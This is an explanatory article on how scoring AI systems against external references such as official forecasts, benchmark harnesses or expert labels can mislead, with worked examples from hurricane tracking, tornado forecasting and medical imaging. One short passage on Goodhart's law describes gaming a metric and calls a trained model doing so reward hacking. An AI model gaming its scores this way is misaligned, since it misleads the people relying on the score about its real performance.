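# Scoring AI systems against an external reference, and how such scores mislead

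## What does it mean to score an AI system against an external reference?

Scoring an AI system means comparing its output with something else. Sometimes the right answer is clear, as when a chess engine wins or loses a game. But often the right answer isn't available when the system is scored. A hospital may not know for certain which of its scans show a cancer, and nobody knows where a storm will be in two days. People then often use an external reference, which is an assessment made outside the system, such as a radiologist's label, a market price, or a government agency's forecast. They measure how close the system's output comes to the reference and treat the result as a grade. This takes little time or money, but the grade is easy to misread because the value of a close match depends on what the reference is for.

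In an invented example, a port authority on the US Gulf coast buys an AI system that predicts where hurricanes will go. The port decides to check the system against the official forecast published by the National Hurricane Center (NHC), a US government agency. At the end of each month, a manager measures the distance between each storm position the system predicted and the position the NHC predicted for the same hour, then averages the distances. The average falls from 19 nautical miles in July to 12 (about 22 kilometres) in August, and the manager writes that the system is improving.

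Perhaps it is, but the port wants to secure its cranes and send ships out in time when a hurricane is coming, and to keep working when one is not. That is the goal, which is what the operator wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The average distance is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that the operator scores in place of the goal, and the NHC's forecast is the external reference. The proxy gap is the difference between how well the system does on the proxy metric and how well it meets the goal. Nobody can quantify the port's gap, since nobody has quantified the goal. But the system might, for example, have stayed within 12 miles of the official forecast throughout a week in which that forecast was wrong and the port closed unnecessarily.

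### Four roles for a reference

The manager has not decided what the NHC forecast is for. It could be a target to match, a baseline to beat, or a stand-in for an outcome that nobody knows yet. A reference can also be the verifying record, the account of what happened that people later use to score forecasts, but no forecast can serve as that record, even an official one.

Suppose the port had instead bought a simpler program that reads the NHC's bulletins and redraws the predicted track on the harbour's own charts. The official forecast is this program's target. A track drawn twelve miles from the forecast is a bad result and an exact match is perfect, wherever the storm then goes, because the program's job is to relay the forecast. Agreement (how often, or how closely, the output matches the reference) is therefore the goal, or very nearly.

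A buyer of a forecasting system usually wants to know where the storm will go, and scoring that forecast requires a record of where the storm went. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses its "best track" as that record. The NHC's *Forecast Verification* describes the best track as the agency's own analysis, made after the storm from all the available data, with a position and a maximum wind for every six hours. Track error is the great-circle distance (the shortest route over the Earth's surface) between the forecast position and the best-track position at the hour the forecast was for. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts the mean track error of the official 48-hour Atlantic forecasts in 2025 at 53.4 nautical miles. The port's 12 miles is not a track error, although it is in the same unit and will look like one in a spreadsheet.

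The best track is itself an approximation of the storm's path. In its *Best Track* entry, the National Weather Service calls it a "subjectively-smoothed representation" and warns that its values may differ from those in the advisories issued during the storm. Landsea and Franklin (2013) explain that analysts revise the old values because some satellite data arrive late, some other data arrive only well after the storm is over, and knowing what a storm did next can help in judging what it was doing at a given moment. Analysts also deliberately remove wobbles too short for a six-hourly series to resolve, so the best track may put the centre of a hurricane with a clearly visible eye 5 to 10 miles or more from its observed position. For this reason among others, as Cangialosi and colleagues note, official forecasts have an "error" even at hour zero, the start of the forecast. That error matters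 little compared with one of 53 miles at two days, but it could matter more to someone choosing between two good systems that differ by a mile at 12 hours.

An error of 53 miles is also hard to judge by itself, and this is where a baseline comes in: a simple or established forecast that a system ought to beat. The NHC turns the comparison into a percentage and calls it skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

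The NHC's usual baseline for tracks is CLIPER5, a climatology-and-persistence model. It predicts a storm's track from how past storms behaved and how the present one is already moving, with no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The NHC treats its accuracy as the "no-skill" level. At 48 hours in 2025, CLIPER5 missed by 190.6 miles on average and the official forecast by 53.4, so the official forecast's skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. A forecast as accurate as the baseline has zero skill, and a less accurate one has negative skill.

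Both errors have to come from the same set of forecasts. Over all 148 of the 48-hour official forecasts the NHC verified in the Atlantic that year, the mean error was the 53.4 miles already given. Over the 135 it used to compare the official forecast with a group of models, the mean was 49.2 miles. The second mean was lower only because the set of cases was different.

Comparing forecasts with a no-skill model helps account for some seasons being harder to predict than others. In 2025, the official 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind in the Atlantic were off by 13.7 knots, compared with 10.0 knots over the previous five years. The no-skill model's wind error also rose, from 16.5 knots to 23.1, in a season when an unusually high share of storms strengthened abruptly. Relative to that model, the forecasters did about as well as before, with skill going from 39.4% to 40.7%, even though their errors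 grew by more than a third.

Critics have argued that CLIPER5 and its counterpart for wind are poor measures of difficulty, and that a consensus of several models would be fairer, especially for judging forecasters. In response, the NHC cites an unpublished study of the years 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the variance in the official forecast's yearly average track error at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baselines remain suitable, "if imperfect", over a season or longer, but are probably less useful for a single storm. A monthly review may cover only two or three storms, so the port's conclusions would be poorly supported even if it replaced its distance with a skill score.

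The baseline in the formula can also be a strong forecast. If it is the official forecast, the result is the percentage by which the new system improves on the NHC. A port that gets the NHC's forecast for free should consider that figure before paying for another forecast. A small distance from the official forecast is not evidence of improvement over it. For example, a system that only copies the official forecast has zero distance from it every month, and also zero skill relative to it.

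Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025, but the NHC did not take the best-track data for its verification of that season until 11 February 2026, and it dated the report 30 March. A manager who has to report at the end of August cannot wait that long and may use the official forecast in place of the outcome. A low distance from that forecast is then evidence of accuracy, but the evidence is only as good as the forecast. For storms that have already passed, a better substitute is the "working best track" that forecasting offices keep while a storm is under way. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) advises them to adjust it as late data come in and to reconstruct the track properly afterwards. A provisional account of what happened should normally be better than a forecast of it, so the port needs the official forecast only for positions that still lie in the future.

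### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A storm is 48 hours away and, for simplicity, every position lies on one east–west line. The best track will eventually put the storm at point X. The official forecast put it 50 nautical miles east of X, and the no-skill baseline put it 200 nautical miles east. Four systems also made forecasts, and one of them is a copier.

| System | Predicted position | Distance from official forecast | Track error | Skill against no-skill baseline | Skill against official forecast |
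|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 50 miles east | 0 | 50 | 75% | 0% |
| A | 60 miles east | 10 | 60 | 70% | −20% |
| B | 10 miles east | 40 | 10 | 95% | 80% |
| C | 90 miles east | 40 | 90 | 55% | −80% |

The port's monthly review would rank the copier first and A second, with B and C tied for last. B and C tie because the review measures how far a system departs from the official forecast and ignores the direction. Scored against the best track, B is far ahead and C is the worst of the four. All four look respectable against the no-skill baseline, including the two that would have left the port worse informed than the free forecast.

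The distance still limits how large or small a system's error can be. If a system's forecast is a distance d from the official forecast, and the official forecast is a distance e from the truth, the system's error must be between the difference of d and e and their sum. That range is 40 to 60 miles for A and 10 to 90 miles for B and C. The same limits hold for averages. The NHC's mean error was 53.4 miles, so a system that stayed on average within 10 miles of the official forecast over the same cases would have had a mean error between 43.4 and 63.4 miles. Closeness to a good reference therefore protects an operator from a disastrous system, but it also means the system can't beat the reference by more than the distance between them.

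That ceiling matters in practice now that some AI models do better than the official forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's model had slightly smaller track errors from 12 to 72 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, and Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that it was ahead again by September 2026. A review like the port's would fault the model for the departures from the official forecast that produced this lead.

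### Where the worry comes from

Economists and social scientists distrusted proxy metrics long before anyone scored neural networks. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote for its conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had adopted targets for the money supply because some measures of it seemed to move with incomes and prices. Those relationships then broke down, especially for the measures chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, recalls the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

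At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more heavily decisions rely on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. The neuroscientist Oliver Braganza discusses both laws in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) and extends the point to AI. He argues that developers have to give a system some function to optimise, and that this function is by definition a proxy for what they want from it.

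Steven Kerr, who writes on management, made the complaint about employers in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of a 1975 article. He describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because underpaid customers complained loudly while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet.

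That story involves two problems. One is that the count of complaints missed most overpayments from the day the company introduced it, before any employee had adapted to it. A proxy gap that exists before anyone optimises the metric is called mis-specification, or a wrong target. The port has one too, because its distance would fail to separate B from C even if nobody tried to improve the figure.

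From here on, "Goodhart's law" means the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. This can happen in more than one way. If the port tied its supplier's fee to the monthly distance, the supplier's easiest way to earn more would be to nudge every prediction towards the NHC's. That would be gaming, which means raising the score in ways that don't serve the goal. When a trained model does this, researchers call it reward hacking, and it can happen without the supplier intending it.

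The last source of a proxy gap is drift, a change over time in what the same metric measures. It can occur even when the metric was well chosen and nobody is optimizing for it. August's storms may have been easier to forecast than July's, so that any two competent forecasts would have been closer together. The reference may also have changed. The 2025 season was the first in which the NHC brought AI-based models into its real-time operations, and if its forecasters come to rely on models like the port's, the official forecast will shift towards the port system's. The manager's average could then fall from 19 miles to 12 without any change to the software.

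## How is a goal turned into a number?

The port manager's 12 miles depended on several choices, most of which nobody at the port would have noticed. Someone had to choose an outcome to measure, a reference to compare the forecasts with, a rule for scoring each comparison, a set of cases to average over, and an interval between scorings. If the port ever uses the figure to make a decision, such as whether to renew the contract, it will also need a pass mark. Each of these choices can leave out part of the goal.

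Choosing the outcome can lose more of the goal than any other step, because people tend to pick an outcome that is easy to measure, as the manager did with storm positions. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives an example from nutrition research, where asking people what they eat is relatively easy but their answers are inaccurate and simple to falsify. He also points out that the goal itself may be incoherent. The harbour master may want to avoid any damage while the finance director wants as few closures as possible, and they can't work out from hurricane tracks how many closures a crane is worth.

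The reference also adds its own errors. Even a record of what happened can be incomplete, as it was in a famous early case of forecast scoring that had several other problems too.

### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. Twice a day in March, April and May, he had stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes over a period of 8 or 16 hours (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). He counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none.

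| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's score was the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which comes to (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored higher. Those forecasts would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

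Finley's forecasts were still worth having if missing a tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, they caught 28 tornadoes and produced 72 false alarms, and 72 divided by 28 is about 2.6. The percentage correct gives both mistakes the same weight, which almost nobody living in a tornado district would do.

Gilbert proposed a score that gave credit only for hits beyond the 1.8 or so that a forecaster would get by luck if 100 tornado forecasts fell at random among the 2,803 occasions. Finley got 0.216 out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm, which gave 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142 by another method. Gilbert's and Peirce's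 scores both give zero to someone who never forecasts a tornado, so they fix the most obvious fault in Finley's. But they give very different results for the same forecasts, and Doolittle later wrote that removing chance from such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

The best probability threshold for a yes/no forecast also depends on the score in use, according to CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research. A forecaster who wants the highest percentage correct should predict a tornado only when its chance is above 50%. Under Peirce's rule, each hit in Finley's data adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so the forecaster should predict a tornado whenever its chance is above 51/2,803, or 1.8%. Two equally knowledgeable forecasters could therefore issue different warnings because their employers chose different formulas.

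Most of Finley's 96.6% came from his sample of cases. If he had left out 2,000 of the quietest occasions, on which he had correctly forecast no tornado, his percentage would have fallen to 88.2% without a change to any forecast that mattered. Critics at the time saw the problem. Hazen stressed the difference between the chance of a tornado on any day of the year and the chance on the 50 or so days when tornadoes are very likely. Clayton observed that forecasters get a higher percentage right in settled weather. An average over all cases can hide how a system performs in the few cases its operator bought it for.

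The scores also depended on the record used to check the forecasts. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct if someone reported a funnel-shaped cloud in the forecast district during the forecast hours. He had more than 800 reporting stations but acknowledged that they were too few to cover the territory. Some of his 72 false alarms may therefore have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, and some of his 2,680 correct negatives may have been misses. Hazen added that observers had trouble telling tornadoes from other destructive storms. He also pointed out that Gilbert's method ignored how far outside a district a tornado had struck. When Hazen gave partial credit according to distance, the forecasts for June 1885 scored 49%. Another critic, Curtis, had scored the same month at 0.14 using Gilbert's method.

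### What a scoring rule rewards

A forecaster who can only say yes or no can't report a 30% chance of a tornado. Allowing probabilities fixes this, but probability forecasts need their own scoring rule, and some rules that seem reasonable encourage forecasters to misstate what they believe.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a tornado is p but states q. The score will be (1 − q)² if the tornado comes and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster should expect

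p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is lowest when q = p, so honesty is the best policy. With absolute error in place of squared error, the expected score is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 if p is below one half and at q = 1 if p is above it. A forecaster who believes a tornado has a 30% chance of occurring expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 30%, but only 0.30 from saying 0%. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast has the lower expected score, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

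Statisticians call a rule like Brier's a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. A proper rule therefore gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but it does nothing to make those beliefs accurate, and two proper rules can rank the same pair of forecasters differently.

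The choice between squared and absolute error also matters when the forecast is a single number. In another invented example, a port faces five equally likely peak winds: 20, 20, 25, 30 and 80 knots. The mean is 35 and the median is 25.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 35 knots (mean) | 520 | 18 |
| 25 knots (median) | 620 | 14 |

In general, squared error favours the mean, because large misses count for so much, and absolute error favours the median. An operator who chooses one of these rules is therefore asking for the mean or the median, even without saying so. The mean here is a wind speed that occurs in none of the five cases, and AI weather models trained to minimise squared error can produce overly smooth forecasts for the same reason. Neither number would help the port much, because it needs to know that there is a one-in-five chance of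 80 knots, and a single wind speed can't convey that.

### Intervals and pass marks

Scoring a system less often makes each score steadier, because it averages more cases, but it also delays feedback. If the cases are independent, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a monthly score from three storms is about twice as noisy as a seasonal score from twelve. Manheim notes that people learn what is expected of them from quick feedback, and that an end-of-year bonus may motivate them less than an immediate response.

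Frequent scoring also tends to leave out consequences that take a long time to appear. Manheim describes a RAND report on automated vehicle safety that separates leading measures from lagging ones. Leading measures are available early but typically have no clear causal connection with safety. Lagging measures can be more precise and more closely connected with safety, but they may come too late to be useful. An operator who insists on a new score every month will usually end up using leading measures.

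A pass mark turns the score into a decision and discards how far above or below the mark a system scored. That can be an advantage. Manheim argues that salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a fixed number are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than people under pressure to maximise sales. But once they reach the number, they have no reason to improve. He describes climate schemes that failed partly because participants who had met their targets had no incentive to do more.

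People may also treat a limit as a target. Manheim gives the example of the legal maximum on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to keep their employees close to the limit, and the crews may have ended up more overworked than before. A target set as a fixed amount of error has another weakness, since forecasters can miss it in a given year merely because that year's storms were hard to predict.

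### Three meanings of "good"

Even a carefully built score covers only part of what people mean by a good forecast. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated three meanings. Consistency is how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is how closely it matches what happened. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

A proper scoring rule removes one reason for forecasters to be inconsistent, but an outsider can't easily check whether they are consistent. When Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied Murphy's scheme to a set of forecasts, they said they could not assess consistency at all. Track errors, Brier scores and the various scores given to Finley's forecasts all measure quality.

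An operator usually wants value, which depends on the user as well as the forecast. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing decisions. If a system halved its track error for storms that stay far out at sea, the port would gain nothing, because it would not have closed for them anyway. A much smaller improvement for storms near the coast could save a week of trade.

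According to Murphy's history of the Finley affair, Nichols argued as early as 1890 that the proper test of the US weather service was its value to the community. He proposed to measure that value by comparing the gains and losses of people who followed the forecasts with what they would have gained or lost by relying on experience and familiar signs in the sky. His method compares the forecasts with a baseline, but by the results of decisions instead of the size of errors. It takes much more work than measuring distances on a map, because someone has to estimate what each decision was worth.

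### Checking a proxy before using it

Medical researchers have long faced this problem because they often cannot wait for the outcome they care about. A trial of a heart drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so they look for a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that can stand in for survival.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s. People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and certain drugs suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. In the trial, patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at a higher rate than patients taking a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as intended.

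In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that a surrogate must meet to rule out such a result. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment a patient received should give no further information about the outcome. Heartbeat regularity did not meet this criterion for the heart drugs, since two patients with equally regular heartbeats had different chances of survival if only one was taking the drug. A surrogate can be correlated with the outcome and still fail the criterion, because a treatment can also affect the outcome by another route.

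Using several short-term measurements at once can make the criterion more plausible. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining them into a surrogate index. An analyst takes historical data that includes both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements. In a new experiment, the analyst applies the model to everyone in the treated and untreated groups. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimate of the long-term effect.

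*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this method. The comparison between the groups in the experiment has to be fair, as it is when the treatment is assigned at random. The short-term measurements have to satisfy Prentice's criterion. And the relationship between short-term and long-term results has to be the same in the experiment as in the historical data.

Hidden common causes can break the second assumption even when the whole effect of a treatment passes through the short-term measurements. Suppose people who like an online service both use it more and stay subscribed for longer. Heavy use and long subscriptions would then go together in historical data, even if getting someone to use the service more did nothing to keep them subscribed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns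 that this kind of confounding makes analysts overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, which researchers call the surrogate paradox, a company increases short-term engagement and loses subscribers as a result.

The most convincing check is to wait for the real outcome and compare. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the surrogate index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A simpler approach, choosing whom to target by their revenue over the first one to six months, did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

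A larger check at Netflix gave a more mixed result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared the surrogate index with results measured after two months in 200 A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a product. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant. As in Finley's case, high agreement was easy to reach, because most tests found no significant effect. A rule that always reported "no effect" would have matched the two-month result nearly four times in five. The error rates for decisions to launch a new feature are more informative. About 21% of the launches that the index would have supported would not have been supported by the two-month result, and the index would have missed 35% of the launches that the two-month result supported.

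Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, start from a company's archive of past tests instead of from assumptions about cause and effect. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. For a single proxy, this works out as

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / spread),

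where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, noise is the variance of the measurement error in this experiment, and spread is how much the proxy's true effects vary from one experiment to another.

The noise shrinks as the experiment grows, so the best proxy depends on the number of users. In an invented example, one metric has an r of 0.8 and noise eight times its spread, while a second has an r of 0.5 and noise half its spread. Their qualities are 0.27 and 0.41, so the second is better. With a hundred times as many users, the qualities become 0.77 and 0.50, and the first is better. A small pilot and a full-scale trial of the same product may therefore need different proxies.

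Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. The random errors in many short-term metrics had a correlation of about 0.6 with those in the long-term outcome, so an analyst who simply correlated the measured results could mistake shared noise for a good proxy. To avoid this, the researchers first estimated the true effects with a statistical model. They then combined three metrics, using weights that depended on the size of each experiment. On tests not used to choose the weights, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric.

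That is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.302 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in long-term effects. The method also assumes that the next experiment will resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and a poor fit where conditions change quickly. The port could similarly look back over several seasons to see whether systems that stayed closer to the official forecast led to fewer needless closures, but an AI system that worked very differently from its predecessors might not follow the pattern.

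### One model, two scores

Even if an operator has made all of these choices well, the test setup can still change the number a great deal, as happened on 3 September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The model played through a harness, which is software that passes it each state of the game and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

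The two harnesses differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long, using features OpenAI built for these purposes.

The two headline figures also come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The harness mattered more than the setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

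OpenAI had raised the issue five weeks earlier, when it had an obvious interest in explaining a low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. It also said that the harness dropped the oldest parts of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

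ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. A company choosing between suppliers might start with the Standard score, while one that already plans to use Astra through OpenAI's service would learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after the launch, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

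## What does agreement with an official assessment measure if the assessment can be wrong?

ARC Prize could score GPT-6 Astra without an expert's opinion because the rules of each game determine which moves work. When a hospital tests an AI system on X-rays, it usually has to compare the system's answers with experts' assessments, which are sometimes wrong. The resulting score measures how often the system agrees with the experts. How much the hospital can infer about accuracy depends on how often the experts are wrong and whether the system is wrong in the same cases.

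### When the errors are independent

Suppose a system answers yes/no questions and is right with probability a, while the reference is right with probability r. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question must match. If their errors are independent, so that the system does no worse on the cases the reference gets wrong than on the others, then

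agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

With a reference that is right 90% of the time, the results are as follows.

| System | Accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| System with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| System with independent errors | 80% | 74% |
| Copier | 90% | 100% |

The system that copies the official assessment ranks first on agreement, as it did in the port's monthly review. A buyer who required 95% agreement would accept that system and reject the one that makes no errors.

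The other three systems are in the right order, and this is true more generally. The formula can be rearranged as

agreement = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a,

which is a straight line that rises with a as long as r is above 0.5. A mediocre reference can therefore still rank systems correctly if the errors are independent, but it makes the differences between them look smaller. With r at 0.9, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes eight points of agreement. With r at 0.75 it becomes five, and a tester needs roughly four times as many cases to detect it as with a perfect reference. At r = 0.5 every system scores 50%, and below that the better systems score worse.

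When questions have more than two possible answers, agreement can rank systems correctly even with a less accurate assessment, because two wrong answers may differ. If there are k options and both the system and the assessment spread their errors evenly over the wrong ones, the ranking holds whenever the assessment's accuracy, r, is above 1/k.

### When the errors overlap

Independence is a strong assumption. A blurred X-ray is hard for a radiologist and for a classifier, and developers often train a system on labels from the same source that they later use to score it. Let b be the share of cases that the system and the reference both get wrong. Without assuming independence,

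agreement = a + r − 1 + 2b.

If the accuracy of the system and the reference stays the same, each percentage point of shared error adds two points of agreement, because a shared error replaces two disagreements, one where only the system was wrong and one where only the reference was.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, of which the reference gets 100 wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
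| Correct answers | 950 | 920 |
| Errors shared with the reference | 5 | 60 |
| Errors of its own | 45 | 20 |
| Reference errors it avoids | 95 | 40 |
| Agreement with the reference | 86% | 94% |

System A is three points more accurate than System B but scores eight points lower on agreement with the reference. In general, the less accurate of two systems scores higher if it shares enough additional errors with the reference to exceed half the accuracy gap, which here means more than 15 cases. Someone who checked only the cases where System B and the reference disagree would miss the 60 errors they share.

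The system's errors can also overlap with the assessment's errors less than chance would predict, in which case agreement makes the system look worse than it is. Olayinka (2026) notes in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* that dependent errors can bias a system's apparent performance in either direction.

### One experiment, two answer keys

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same human decisions against two expert references. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student judged the images in two sessions 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order. This crossover design let the researchers compare each student's decisions with and without the classifier. In the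 AI session, the students gave a first diagnosis, saw the classifier's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis.

The researchers chose 50 images so that the classifier would match the public labels on only 35 of them. They wanted to see whether students would overrule it.

Those labels came from a public repository and range from 0 (no arthritis) to 4. The researchers picked 25 images with grade 0 and 25 with grade 2 or above, leaving out grade 1, the doubtful grade. Measured against these labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002).

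For the second reference, one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents graded the images without seeing the public labels, the classifier's answers or one another's grades. They then discussed the images on which they had not all reached the same conclusion. They gave 23 of the 50 images a final grade of 1. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the gain was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

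The students' first and final answers in the AI session make it possible to see where the benefit went.

| Images | Reference | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Public labels | 184 | 59 | +4.9 points |
| 23 that the panel graded doubtful | Public labels | 116 | 26 | +7.7 points |
| Other 27 | Public labels | 68 | 33 | +2.5 points |
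| Other 27 | Panel | 61 | 40 | +1.5 points |

Most of the gain came from the images that the panel could not classify. On those, the AI moved students towards the public label, and the scoring counted each move as an improvement. These moves may have been improvements, but the panel's grades cannot show whether they were.

On the 27 images, the gain was also not significant under the public labels, so dropping the doubtful images mattered more than changing the labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore also analyzed all 50 images, counting grade 1 first as healthy and then as arthritic, and the gain was not significant either way. But two secondary tests on the 27 images found a small significant benefit under the panel's grades (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046), and 27 images are too few to rule out a benefit. The higher accuracy under the panel's grades is also less impressive than it looks, because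 21 of the 27 images showed arthritis and a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%.

The panel's own reliability was poor. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Before their discussion, the three readers reached 0.181 on the full five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes/no question, although they were within one grade of each other 84% of the time. Their grades were also higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have been stricter. After discussion, they sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of grades beforehand. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions changed between two expert references, not that the panel was right.

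The researchers also did not find that the classifier shared the mistakes of the labels it had learned from. It matched the public label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the other 22. But the experiment was poorly suited to testing this, because the researchers had fixed the mix of the classifier's errors when they chose the images.

Some of the secondary findings changed even more. When the researchers left out the doubtful images, every instance of over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) was a missed case of arthritis. When they counted those images as healthy, 247 of 354 instances were false alarms. A hospital worried about missed diagnoses could get opposite safety advice depending on how the researchers treated 23 doubtful knee images. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the public labels,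 but under the panel's grades the association was no longer significant and its direction reversed.

### When experts supply the ground truth

AI developers call labels like these "ground truth". According to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, the term has been in use since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it can mean a direct measurement at ground level as opposed to an interpretation of data collected from a distance. A radiologist's reading of a scan is an interpretation of an image, so calling it ground truth nearly reverses the original meaning.

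Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied a large US hospital that accepted such labels as correct. They spent 11 months in 2019 observing managers in the radiology department as they evaluated five AI tools, all of which had good published scores. A tool that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, for example, had an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect.) None of the tools met expectations in the hospital's own pilots, and one manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious".

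The managers blamed the tools at first, and then began to doubt the labels. One manager said of the department's usual standard, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" The bone age pilot used the average of two senior radiologists' estimates as its reference. But radiologists use different atlases to judge bone age, and the same radiologist may judge an X-ray differently on another day. When the tool disagreed with the two radiologists, the managers could not tell from the pilot whether the tool was wrong, the radiologists were wrong, or the developers' experts had followed a different standard.

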